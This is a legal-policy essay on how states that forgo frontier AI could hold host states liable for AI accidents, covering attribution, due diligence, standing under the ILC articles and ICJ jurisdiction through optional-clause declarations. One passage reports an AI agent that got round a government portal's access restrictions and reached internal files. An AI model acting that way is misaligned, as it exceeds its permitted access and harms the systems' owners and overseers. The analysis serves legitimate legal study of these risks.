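# Standing, forum and remedies for states harmed by another state's AI systems

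## What an accident assurance promises and what a claimant must show

An accident assurance is one state's promise to another to prevent AI accidents that harm the second state, and to repair the harm if they happen. The state that gives the assurance, the host state, has advanced AI systems developed or running under its jurisdiction. The state that receives it, the forgoing state, has agreed not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

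A state that stays out of frontier AI gives up income and influence but is still exposed to accidents, because its hospitals and banks use the same internet as everyone else's. It has no say in the host state's safety rules, and no right to inspect the laboratories unless a treaty grants one. It probably also loses some of the expertise it would need to work out what caused an accident. It therefore has good reason to ask for an enforceable assurance in return for staying out.

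The accident assurance is only a proposal, with no known example in force. Scholefield, Martin and Barten noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that many existing international initiatives on AI rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The most similar idea is probably the "sovereignty guarantee" in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), under which a state developing AI would promise, for example, not to build technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. That guarantee does not cover accidents, and the paper's discussion of it assumes that the state already takes verifiable measures against losing control of its systems.

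A small accident of this kind has already happened. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, which the company's researchers had set to work on public medicine spending, got round the access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached internal files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The government believes that the agent reached no personal data. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a review, asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and said that the incident would inform Australia's AI legislation. These steps concern the company and Australian law. None is a claim against the United States, and it is not obvious what Australia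 would have alleged in one.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose, hypothetically, that the damage is much greater. States A, B and C are parties to one treaty. Under it B has given up frontier AI, and A has given an accident assurance. A private company in A runs AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computer networks with little human supervision. By accident the agents disable hospital and payment systems in B for nine days. State B counts its losses at US$600 million:

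- 40 million for repairs
- 110 million for emergency care and cover
- 450 million in lost output

State C suffers no harm at all.

### What makes a state responsible

The law of state responsibility determines whether State A must answer for this. The standard text is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty, but judges and arbitrators were citing them while they were still drafts.

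Article 2 requires conduct that is attributable to the state and that breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be an act or an omission. If both requirements are met, article 31 obliges the state to make full reparation for the injury the breach caused, though the parties may dispute causation and the amount owed at length. The claimant generally does not have to show that anyone intended harm, and whether it must show damage depends on the particular obligation. State A cannot defend itself by arguing that its own law allowed what the company did.

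The first difficulty in B's case is attribution. International law attributes to a state the conduct of its organs of government, and of people who act on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. It does not attribute the conduct of private persons as such, partly to respect their autonomy. The rule might well cover a company that runs agents for a defence ministry on the ministry's orders, or one whose conduct the government later adopted as its own. It does not cover an ordinary commercial developer, even a large one whose presence the government welcomes.

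State B must therefore look for something that A itself did or failed to do, and it has good precedents. The militant students who seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible because its authorities had failed to protect the embassy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines that Albania had not laid damaged British ships in Albanian waters. The Court held Albania responsible because it knew of the mines, or must have known, and warned nobody.

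In the same way, B would accuse A's regulators of licensing the agents without testing them, ignoring a fault that the company had reported, or learning about the outage and keeping quiet. The wrongful conduct would be the regulators' omission, and the agents' behaviour would matter only as its consequence. This case is harder to make than "your company's software shut down our hospitals" because it requires B to know what went on inside A's government.

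A treaty can change the rule on attribution. The International Law Commission notes that the limits on attribution apply only "in the absence of a specific undertaking or guarantee", and an assurance could be such an undertaking. If it provides that A will answer for AI systems run within its jurisdiction as if its own organs ran them, B no longer has to show that A failed to regulate them properly.

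### Promises of care and promises of result

The drafter next chooses how much A promises. The cautious version is a promise of due diligence, the duty to use all reasonably available means to prevent harm. This is a duty of conduct, so A has kept its promise if it does what it reasonably can and the accident happens anyway.

Due diligence does impose specific duties, though. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* sets out what the ICJ required of states in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, and it must be vigilant enough to make the system work. It must actively seek out the scientific information needed to assess the risk, and it may have to notify and consult other states. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and the Court called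 it "stringent" for climate change. These requirements concern environmental harm, and a court might hesitate to apply them to payment systems. A treaty could avoid that argument by including the same requirements.

Under such a clause, B would have to show that the harm came from A and that A failed to take a reasonable measure available to it. The Australian dates show how difficult this could be. OpenAI found the June breach 54 days after it happened. A regulator that depended on company reports would have known nothing before then, and an outage like B's would have been over for more than six weeks. A would argue that it could not act on what it did not know. B would have to answer that relying on company reports was itself a failure of vigilance. B's argument seems better to me, but it would require expert evidence about what monitoring was feasible at the time, and it could easily fail.

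The alternative is a promise of result, in which State A warrants that no AI system within its jurisdiction will cause this kind of harm in State B. State B must then prove the harm and where it came from, and A's precautions are no defence. A would have to argue that the event falls outside the wording of the promise, or rely on one of the few general excuses that international law recognises, such as force majeure.

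Drafters have to be careful with the word "prevent". The International Law Commission observes that tribunals and states usually read obligations of prevention as best-efforts obligations, "without warranting that the event will not occur". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, contains a draft treaty under which each party "prohibits and prevents" dangerous AI development within its borders. "Prohibits" calls for a definite act, so a state that passes no law has plainly broken its promise, but a tribunal could well read "prevents" as a duty to try. A forgoing state that wants a guaranteed result should ask for a clause that makes the host state responsible whatever care it took.

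Under article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If A has promised only to prevent accidents, it may dismantle its AI regulator and B will have no breach to complain of until an accident happens. The states can avoid this by writing the precautions into the assurance as separate duties, such as licensing developers, inspecting them, and reporting incidents abroad within three days. Failing to do any of these would then be a breach even without an accident.

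Neither kind of promise has to be enough on its own, because A can also promise to pay. General international law leaves a gap here, since the law of state responsibility does not cover harm that happens despite due care. The Commission opened a separate topic for such harm in 1978. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the Commission's rapporteur on the subject from 1997 to 2006, describes how hard the gap was to fill. An earlier rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, at first proposed strict liability for states. Critics objected that the activities in question were lawful. Developing countries also did not want to answer for plants that foreign multinationals controlled, and they had in mind the gas disaster at the American company Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Barbosa gave way, and in the later proposals the state answered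 only for a failure of due diligence, while the operator was liable without fault.

The Bhopal objection has little force for frontier AI because the likely host states are rich and powerful, and the developers are mostly their own companies. A host state would surely still object that the activity is lawful, but a state can accept by treaty what it would not accept as a general rule. The International Law Commission treats a duty to compensate for lawful activity as an obligation like any other, which the state breaches by not paying. A host state may even prefer such a duty, since it can pay without admitting wrongdoing.

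| What A promises | What B must prove | What A will probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| To take all reasonable measures to prevent AI accidents that harm B | The harm, its origin in A, and a reasonable measure that A neglected | Its supervision was adequate and the accident happened anyway |
| That no AI system within its jurisdiction will cause such harm | The harm and its origin in A | The event falls outside the promise, or force majeure excuses it |
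| To compensate B for such harm, whatever care A took | The harm, its origin in A, the amount, and A's failure to pay | The loss is smaller than B says, or the promise does not cover it |

B has to prove the origin of the harm under each of these promises, and with software agents that may be the hardest fact to prove.

### Whether states already owe a duty to regulate AI

An assurance would matter less if the duty already existed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the duty does exist, at least for the risk that AI causes human extinction. The paper starts from the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible damage. It traces how the principle spread from environmental treaties into public health and trade law, and concludes that the principle is now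 part of the general principles of international law.

Druzin and colleagues then combine this with the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to deal with reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities. Since this is a duty to protect people, it covers threats from private companies. Druzin and colleagues also rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for the view that a state can be responsible for harm abroad that originates in its territory. On this combined argument, a state that leaves frontier developers unregulated is already in breach.

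The argument's main weakness is its first step. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact meaning of the precautionary principle, and so what it obliges states to do, "remains unclear". They also cite authorities against them, including a scholar who confines the principle to the environment and a World Trade Organization panel which found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law. The human rights cases give the argument firmer support, but they concern known kinds of danger, such as reservoirs and waste sites. The article also leaves open what form the regulation should take, so a tribunal would have no standard for judging A's conduct. Finally, a nine-day outage is far less severe than extinction, although B could fairly say that losing its hospitals threatened lives.

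The other obvious candidate is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem points to a continuing debate over whether this duty is a rule of customary law, and asks whether a state can breach it unintentionally. The second question could decide a case about an accident. A state relying on general law would have to argue that an obligation existed before it could argue that A had broken it. I think the main legal value of an assurance is that it settles whether the obligation exists.

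### Standing, jurisdiction and merits

The discussion so far covers the merits, that is, whether A broke an obligation and must repair the harm. A tribunal will consider the merits only if the claimant first succeeds on two other questions.

A state has standing to bring a particular claim if the other state owed it the obligation in question. State B's hospitals are down, while State C lost nothing but is party to the same treaty and may want State A to keep its promises. Whether C can sue as well depends partly on how the treaty frames the duty.

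Jurisdiction is the power of a court or tribunal to decide the case, and it depends on the consent of both states. Breaking a treaty does not amount to consent. Even if State A clearly promised a result and State B can prove all its losses, there may be no court in which A has agreed to appear.

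## Who may bring the claim

State B should have little trouble showing that it may sue, but State C has to explain why it has a legal interest in another country's nine days without hospitals. Whether C can sue also matters to B. B's banks may run on A's cloud services and its army may use A's weapons, so B may decide that suing is not worth it. If only B can claim, A can escape its promise by putting pressure on B.

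### Injured states and other states

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility divide claimants into two classes. Article 42 defines the first, the injured state, as one to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation individually, as under a treaty between the two. If the wrongdoer owed the obligation to a group of states, or to the international community as a whole, a state counts as injured when the breach specially affects it. It also counts as injured when the breach radically changes the position of all the states that are still performing the obligation. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because each party gives up its weapons on the understanding that the others will too.

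Under Article 48, a state that is not injured can still hold the wrongdoer responsible for breaching a duty to the international community as a whole, or a duty to a group that includes that state if the duty was "established for the protection of a collective interest of the group". An *erga omnes partes* duty is one that each party to a treaty owes to all the others, and an *erga omnes* duty is one that each state owes to every other state. *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026) contrasts both with bilateral obligations, which run between two states and protect the individual interests of each.

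State B is an injured state whether A made its promise to B individually or to all the parties. An individual promise is enough by itself. If A made the promise to all the parties, B qualifies because the outage specially affected it, since only B's hospitals and payment systems went down.

State C is not specially affected. Had the agents also frozen bank transfers in C for a day, C could argue that it was injured too and claim its own losses. C could also argue that it was injured if another forgoing state secretly built a frontier system, because that would undermine the bargain for the others and give them good reason to reconsider their own restraint. A single accident in B hardly changes C's position that much, so C has to rely on article 48.

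B may need article 48 as well. Suppose A closes its AI licensing office and no accident has happened yet. If A owes the licensing duty to all the parties, B and C can both demand that A reopen the office, but neither is an injured state, because the closure has not specially affected anyone. If A owes the duty to B individually, B is injured as soon as A breaches it, even without damage.

### How the Court came to hear non-injured states

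In 1966 C would have had almost no chance. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. The judges split seven to seven, and the President's casting vote defeated the claim (Zaręba, 2025, *The Evolution of the International Court of Justice's Approach*). The Court held that individual members of the League had no right to enforce the mandate. It added that international law did not recognise a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest.

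Four years later, however, the Court said in *Barcelona Traction* that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, as distinct from duties to a particular state. Its examples were the duties arising from the bans on aggression and genocide, and from basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. Because these rights are so important, the Court said, all states have a legal interest in protecting them. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company and lost, and the remark did not affect that result. The Court did not make clear whether an unharmed state could sue on such a duty.

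In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who was living in Senegal and was accused of torture. The International Court of Justice held that all parties to the Convention against Torture have a common interest in compliance, so any of them may bring a claim. It added that if a claimant needed a special interest, in many cases no state could sue. Chen (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, identifies this as the first judgment to connect duties based on a common interest with standing.

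The Gambia's case against Myanmar was a harder test of whether an uninjured state may sue. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh in 2017. The Gambia, in West Africa, had no direct connection with these events, but in 2019 it sued Myanmar in the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. Myanmar objected that Bangladesh was the injured state. Bangladesh could not sue, because it had excluded the Court's jurisdiction when it joined the Convention, and Myanmar argued that an uninjured state should not be able to bypass that exclusion. The Court rejected the objection in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), holding that the victims' nationality was irrelevant and that the refugees' arrival in Bangladesh did not affect the rights of other parties to the Convention.

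Chen points out that the Court did not decide whether Bangladesh was an injured state. The case is the most useful precedent for C. Under a treaty of the right kind, C could sue even if B, which suffered the harm, chooses to stay silent.

All of these successful claims rested on treaties. The climate advisory opinion of July 2025 also covered customary law. In paragraph 440 the Court held that states owe all other states their customary duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, including the duty to prevent significant harm across borders. It treated the duties in the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement as owed to all parties to those treaties, though in paragraph 441 it referred more narrowly to the "main mitigation obligations". In paragraph 442 it confirmed that states may invoke responsibility for breaches of these duties even if they are not injured, and in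 paragraph 443 it set out what such states may claim.

Urs (2025), in *Open the Floodgates*, identifies a weak step in this reasoning. In the torture and genocide cases, the Court found the right to sue by interpreting the object and purpose of a treaty. Customary law has no treaty text to interpret, and the Court seems to have extended the right by analogy. The opinion is also advisory, so it does not bind any state as a judgment binds the parties to a case. As of early 2026, Jackson and Paddeu knew of only one case that relied even partly on customary duties of this kind, Nicaragua's claim against Germany. C would have a much more secure basis for standing under a treaty.

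### What a non-injured state may ask for

In paragraph 443 of the climate opinion the Court said that a non-injured state may pursue a claim but "may not claim reparation for itself". It may ask for three things:

- an end to the breach
- assurances and guarantees that the wrongdoer will not repeat it
- reparation in the interest of the injured state, or of the people the duty was meant to protect

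C can ask the Court to order reparation, but not for C's own benefit. Papadaki (2026), in *In a general manner*, is therefore too strict in summarising this as a right to invoke responsibility without seeking reparation.

| What the claimant asks for | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|
| An end to a breach that is still going on | Yes | Yes |
| Assurances and guarantees against repetition | Yes | Yes |
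| Reparation for B's losses of US$600 million | Yes | Yes, but only in B's interest |
| Reimbursement of C's spending on extra network security after the outage | Not applicable | No |

The first row depends on how B and C describe the breach. If the breach is the outage, it ended after nine days and there is nothing left to stop. If it is A's failure to inspect its developers, it may well be continuing, and C can ask for an order that A begin inspections. Such an order could matter more than money to a state that still faces the same risk.

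The rule in the third row had little support until recently. In 2001 the International Law Commission acknowledged that this part of article 48 partly developed the law instead of recording it. Jackson and Paddeu note that the Court adopted the rule in 2025 without citing any state practice. On 19 November 2026 the Court applied it in its final judgment on The Gambia's claim, finding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the Court had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured.

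Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court ordered Myanmar to allow the Rohingya to return safely, help reunite families, and pay compensation where restitution is materially impossible. The Court did not fix an amount. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and propose compensation for whatever restitution cannot repair.

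The judgment helps C less than it may seem to, because B has a government that can claim for it. The Rohingya lived in Myanmar, under the state that was persecuting them, and had no government that would claim for them. The Commission noted in its commentary on article 48 that a claimant may have to show that it is acting in the injured party's interest, and that an injured state's government can speak for that interest. A tribunal would therefore probably want to hear from B before ordering A to pay US$600 million at C's request. If B objected, C could probably ask only for inspections and guarantees.

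Jackson and Paddeu list other problems that courts have yet to solve, including whether a judgment that C obtained would prevent B from suing later over the same outage, and how to make sure the reparation reaches the people it is meant for.

### Whether an AI safety duty is owed to all

No international court has ruled on whether states owe AI safety duties to all other states. C would have to argue from the criteria the Court has used for other duties, and lawyers disagree about what those criteria are.

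The Court has always looked for a common interest, which it finds in a treaty's object and purpose, often by quoting the preamble. The climate treaties call climate change "a common concern of humankind", and the Court relied on that phrase. A treaty whose parties agreed to restrain AI development because of a shared danger would easily meet this test. The test may be too easy to meet, since almost any treaty with many parties serves some collective interest. Jackson and Paddeu quote the jurist James Crawford making this point.

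Under customary law the common interest is harder to show. In the climate opinion the Court referred to "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". B's hospitals are not a commons, and although the internet connects them to the rest of the world, its cables and servers mostly have owners and are on some state's territory. C would have a stronger argument if the danger were an AI system that escapes human control and could harm any country. Even then, a link to a common good may not be enough because, as Jackson and Paddeu observe, the Court said only that "certain" rules about such goods produce duties owed to all, and did not explain how to identify those rules.

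The Court's reason in *Barcelona Traction* was the importance of the rights involved. Urs finds no such requirement in the climate opinion and concludes that a common interest may now be sufficient. Chen thinks the Court applied it implicitly, because the opinion repeats the earlier judgment's statement that such duties are by their nature the concern of all states. If Chen is right, C must also show that the rights involved are important enough. It could invoke the right to life, as Druzin and colleagues do for the risk of extinction, and this would cover the 110 million that B spent on emergency care. The argument would be much less convincing for the 450 million in lost output, because lost sales are far less grave than slavery or genocide.

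Some lawyers look at whether a state can perform a duty towards one state while breaching it towards another. State A can do this with duties towards diplomats, by protecting B's embassy and neglecting C's, and with a promise to repair harm, by paying B and refusing C. It cannot do this with a duty to license laboratories, because the same inspection protects both B and C.

The Court has never formally adopted this criterion, though it might seem to favour C on licensing. It came closest in 2012 and 2022, when it reasoned that there might otherwise be nobody able to sue. It left that reasoning out of the climate opinion, and Chen concludes that the reasoning was never part of the test. It would not have helped C much after the outage, since B can sue.

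The last possible criterion comes from the words "main mitigation obligations" in paragraph 441. It is unclear whether the Court meant to limit standing to a treaty's main duties or was only giving an example. Chen sees an emerging test in the phrase and connects it with a proposal by Claus Kress, who sat as a judge in The Gambia's case. Kress distinguished duties central to a treaty's common purpose from those "markedly peripheral" to it. Chen reports one scholar's fear that, without such a limit, a state could sue over small differences between another state's criminal law and the Genocide Convention's definition, even if no genocide had occurred.

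In an AI treaty, a ban on systems that nobody can control would surely be central, and developer licensing probably would be too. A duty to report incidents abroad within three days is less clearly central, and some commentators exclude reporting duties altogether. Excluding them would be a problem for C, because late reporting, as in the Australian case, may be the breach that worries other states most.

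If C relied on customary law alone, it would probably lose. It would first have to prove that general law contains the duty, which is doubtful, and then that A owes the duty to everyone. The climate opinion is its best authority, but the comparison is weak. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in one atmosphere, while an outage has a particular source and particular victims, even if finding the source is difficult. The Court could also rely on climate treaties that nearly every state has joined, but there is no equivalent treaty on AI accidents.

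C can reply that the law has moved quickly. As Urs notes, members of the International Law Commission disagreed in 2018 about whether the duty to protect the atmosphere was owed to all, and in 2025 the Court treated the matter as settled. That gives C some hope, but a state would be unwise to rely on it when giving up frontier AI.

C's chances are much better under a treaty with a clear collective purpose, at least for the central duties. Even under such treaties, the Court has expressly accepted standing for uninjured states in actual disputes only under the conventions on torture and genocide. It let Australia sue Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, but Japan did not contest Australia's standing, whereas A would certainly contest C's.

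### Whether wide standing drives states away from the Court

The Court took five short paragraphs to allow claims by any state and gave little justification. Urs's main practical objection is that states will become reluctant in response to accept the Court's jurisdiction over environmental disputes. Because no state has to accept that jurisdiction, the rule could leave no state able to sue.

Jackson and Paddeu do not answer this prediction directly. They agree with Urs that the Court's reasoning was thin, but they welcome the result, because a state that harms a shared good could otherwise avoid repairing the damage whenever no individual state was injured. They also stress that an uninjured state needs a basis for jurisdiction like any other claimant, so wide standing alone does not bring a state before the Court. This is at best a partial reply, because states can still avoid such claims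 by withholding their consent, as Urs expects them to do.

Chen is less worried than Urs about a flood of cases. On Chen's reading, injured and uninjured states have the same right to sue but can obtain different remedies, and the "main obligations" test may keep minor complaints out. Chen still expects standing to broaden. As early as 2022, the summary of *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* mentioned a possible need to balance the protection of community interests against the risk of proliferating disputes.

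Urs gives no example of a state that has refused consent for this reason, so the objection is a prediction, though a plausible one for AI. Most states that joined the Genocide Convention probably did not expect to be defendants, but under an AI treaty A would know from the start that it was one of a few possible defendants and that every forgoing state was a possible claimant. It might accept a court for disputes with B but refuse one open to fifty governments, some of them its rivals. The forgoing states would then have to decide how much they would give up for C's right to sue.

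### Wording that gives C standing

A bilateral assurance does not solve C's problem. If A makes its promise to B alone, it owes the obligation only to B, and there is no group whose collective interest C could invoke under article 48. The law of treaties allows A and B to deliberately give C, as a third state, a right to enforce the promise, but C cannot assume that they have done so. If A gave C an identical assurance in a separate treaty, C could sue over accidents in C but still not over the outage in B.

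Putting all the promises into one treaty is not necessarily enough either. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has nearly every state as a party, but its duties operate between pairs of states. A clause under which A "shall compensate each forgoing Party for harm in its territory" could work in the same way, as a bundle of separate promises to B, C and the rest. C needs a clause that expressly makes the duties collective. It could read:

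> Each Party owes the obligations in Articles 3 to 5 to all other Parties, for the protection of their common interest in the safe development of AI. If a Party breaches one of these obligations, any other Party may invoke the breaching Party's responsibility and use the procedures in Article 12, whether or not the breach has harmed the claimant. A claimant not harmed by the breach may seek an end to the breach, guarantees against repetition, and reparation payable to the Party harmed.

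The first sentence follows the language of article 48 and lists the duties it covers, so C does not have to argue about which obligations are the main ones. If the parties want C to be able to sue over late incident reports, they should put the reporting duty in one of the listed articles. The second sentence removes the need to show a special interest and gives C access to the treaty's dispute procedure. Without that access, C would have standing but might have no court to go to. The third sentence settles the remedies, so C does not have to rely on a rule that the Court has only just begun to apply.

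The Court might infer most of this from a well-written preamble, as it did for the torture and genocide conventions. But judges have objected to such inferences. Xue Hanqin dissented in both *Belgium v. Senegal* and The Gambia's case, arguing in part that the drafting states had not intended to let uninjured parties sue. A clause expressly allowing those parties to sue would answer that objection.

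If A refuses the whole clause, the forgoing states can offer to limit it. They could let C seek inspections and guarantees but leave compensation to B. They could also make C notify B and wait six months before suing, so that B has the first chance to act. B may want such limits too, because a lawsuit by C could expose weaknesses in B's hospital networks or disrupt a settlement that B is quietly negotiating with A. The treaty should therefore state whether a settlement between A and B also ends C's claim. A reasonable compromise would let B settle its claim for money but leave C free to demand that A correct the failure that caused the accident.

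## Whether the International Court of Justice can hear the case

Even if a treaty gives B and C an undisputed right to sue, they still need a court with power over A. The obvious candidate is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the main court of the United Nations. Every UN member is a party to the Court's Statute, but joining the UN does not mean agreeing to be sued there. Unless A has separately consented, the Court will dismiss B's claim without considering why the hospitals went down.

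### Four forms of consent

Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, sets out four ways in which a state can consent:

- A and B can sign a special agreement that submits an existing dispute to the Court. Canada and the United States did this for their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine.
- B can file a claim without A's consent, and A can accept the case afterwards. Lawyers call this *forum prorogatum*. The Court's first case, *Corfu Channel*, went ahead because the judges read a letter from Albania as acceptance.
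- A and B can both be parties to a treaty with a jurisdiction clause, or to a general treaty on settling disputes.
- A can accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance under the optional clause, article 36(2) of the Statute.

The first two depend on A's goodwill after A learns that B wants US$600 million. A jurisdiction clause is a much better basis, but A has to agree to it when it signs the assurance. The optional clause may already be in place without any treaty on AI. It covers any question of international law, including customary law, so it matters most to a state that has no treaty to rely on. According to Penny, claimants have used it in only about one ICJ case in three, and have relied on treaty clauses more often.

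### Which states have accepted the optional clause

A state accepts the optional clause by depositing a declaration with the UN Secretary-General. The declaration applies only in relation to other states that have made one. Iceland deposited its declaration on 26 February 2026, bringing the total to 75, or 39 per cent of the UN's 193 members (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*).

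Most declarations have reservations that limit which disputes the Court can hear. Before Iceland joined, Penny counted at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations, or 78 per cent. Iceland's declaration limits its acceptance only for disputes about the law of the sea (United Nations, *Iceland*, 2026), so it would cover a claim over an AI accident. The Dutch declaration is almost as broad and covers any dispute about events of the previous hundred years.

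The table below covers eleven states that develop advanced AI. It draws on the UN's official list, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. Germany's row follows its newer declaration of October 2025, which the German Bundestag printed in *Änderung der Erklärung über die Anerkennung der obligatorischen Zuständigkeit des Internationalen Gerichtshofs* (2025). Japan's row follows its October 2015 declaration.

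| State | Accepts? | Military or security disputes excluded | Excludes disputes with another agreed method of settlement | Facts covered | Opponents excluded | Notice before suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, gave notice in October 1985 | – | – | – | – | – |
| China | No, disowned a 1946 declaration in 1972 | – | – | – | – | – |
| France | No, since January 1974 | – | – | – | – | – |
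| Israel | No, since November 1985 | – | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | No declaration | – | – | – | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | No declaration | – | – | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Nuclear weapons only | Yes | After 1 January 1987 | Present and former Commonwealth members | Six months |
| Germany | Yes | Armed forces abroad, military use of German territory | Yes | After 30 April 2008 | None | Six months |
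| Canada | Yes | None | Yes | After 10 May 1994 | Commonwealth members | Six months |
| Japan | Yes | None | Yes, if the method is binding | After 15 September 1958 | None | None |
| India | Yes | Hostilities, self-defence, national security measures | Yes | After its 2019 declaration | Present and former Commonwealth members, states without diplomatic relations | None |

All five accepting states also have an "anti-ambush" reservation, which excludes claims by a state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before suing, or only for that case. A forgoing state with no declaration should therefore deposit one when it signs the assurance, because it will be too late after an accident. All five have also kept the right to change or end their declarations with immediate effect.

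### What the reservations would do to an AI claim

Six of the eleven states have no optional clause declaration in force. If A is the United States or China, the two most likely host states, B cannot use the clause to bring A before the Court.

B could accidentally lose access to the Court against the other five, because their declarations exclude disputes that the parties have agreed to settle in some other way. If the assurance sends disputes to arbitrators, B probably cannot use the optional clause. A might even argue that a promise to consult, or to refer technical questions to a joint committee, is also an agreement to settle disputes in another way. Drafters who want to keep the Court available should add that nothing in the assurance prevents a party from going there.

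Latvia's declaration contains a broad exclusion, covering any dispute concerning a treaty that provides for a binding method of settlement or for "a mechanism for monitoring implementation". A dispute concerning an AI treaty with international inspectors would fall within this exclusion, so B could not take it to the Court, even though the inspections had given B its evidence.

The military reservations would probably not affect B's claim about a commercial company's agents, but military and commercial uses may be hard to separate. Germany excludes any dispute that "relates to, arises from or is connected with" the use of its territory for military purposes. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, gives the American air base at Ramstein as an example of what this protects. If a developer served the army and commercial customers from the same data centre, Germany could argue that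 an outage that began there was connected with military use. India's exclusion of measures for national security and defence is at least as broad.

India also excludes disputes about a multilateral treaty unless all its parties join the case or India agrees specially. If the assurance had fifty parties, one absent party would be enough to stop B. The forgoing states would then have to choose between a multilateral treaty, which C needs for its standing, and a bilateral one, which would be better for B. The United States once had a similar reservation. When Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s, the Court set the UN Charter aside and decided the case under customary law, which also prohibits the use of force. B could not count on the same solution, because it is doubtful that customary law contains a duty to prevent AI accidents.

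The cut-off dates matter less, because AI accidents are recent. They could still matter if A made a new declaration after the accident's causes arose. India excludes disputes whose "causes" or "origins" existed before its declaration. A host state whose declaration used that wording could argue that the dispute over the outage originated in a licence it had granted years earlier.

### Reciprocity

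A reservation also works against the state that made it. The Court has jurisdiction only as far as the two declarations overlap, so a defendant may rely on a limit in the claimant's declaration. When France sued Norway on behalf of French holders of Norwegian bonds, France's declaration excluded matters that France itself considered domestic. Norway had made no such reservation, but it invoked France's, and the Court dismissed the case in 1957.

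Suppose that B's declaration has an exclusion for national security, worded like India's, and A's has none. Suppose also that A's regulators excused the company from testing its agents because it held a defence contract. A could then argue that the exemption was a national security measure and that B's own reservation keeps the dispute out of court.

B can guard against this by declaring that its reservations do not apply to disputes about AI accidents. B risks little by doing so, because it has given up frontier AI and is unlikely to be the defendant in such a case. It should make the change early. Portugal's anti-ambush reservation expressly covers claimants that have recently amended their declarations to include the dispute, and A might argue that the ordinary wording of such reservations covers them too.

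### Changing a declaration before the claim arrives

The Court held in *Nicaragua v. United States* that reciprocity does not apply to the formalities for ending a declaration accepting its jurisdiction. Nicaragua had brought the case over the mining of its harbours and American support for the Contra rebels.

On 6 April 1984, expecting Nicaragua to sue, the United States told the UN that its 1946 declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. Nicaragua filed its case three days later. The declaration had promised six months' notice of termination, but the United States argued that reciprocity freed it from this promise because Nicaragua could end its own declaration at once.

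The Court disagreed, holding that reciprocity concerns the scope of the states' commitments and not the formal conditions for ending them, and that the six-month promise was an "inescapable" obligation. It added that Nicaragua could not have withdrawn at once either, because a state must give reasonable notice to end a declaration that has no termination terms, and three days was too short. In November 1984 the Court found that it had jurisdiction.

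The United States gave notice on 7 October 1985 that it was ending its declaration altogether. The case continued, because withdrawal does not end the Court's jurisdiction over a claim already filed. The Court ruled against the United States in June 1986, and the United States did not comply. France had also withdrawn its declaration in 1974, after the Court issued an interim order against its nuclear tests in the Pacific.

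Given the judgment, if A will accept only the optional clause, B's negotiators should ask it to promise in its declaration not to withdraw for a fixed period, or not to withdraw without long notice. Norway's declaration, for example, renews automatically every five years unless Norway gives notice at least six months before the current period ends. But the judgment also led governments to protect their freedom to withdraw. Penny cites the scholar Vanda Lamm for a large increase, since the Nicaragua case, in declarations that expressly allow withdrawal with immediate effect.

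Canada used that freedom on 10 May 1994, when it excluded from its declaration disputes about its enforcement measures against vessels in a defined area of the north-west Atlantic. Two days later a new law took effect that allowed Canadian officers to act against foreign trawlers beyond the 200-mile limit. In March 1995 officers boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into a Canadian port. Spain then brought the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case against Canada.

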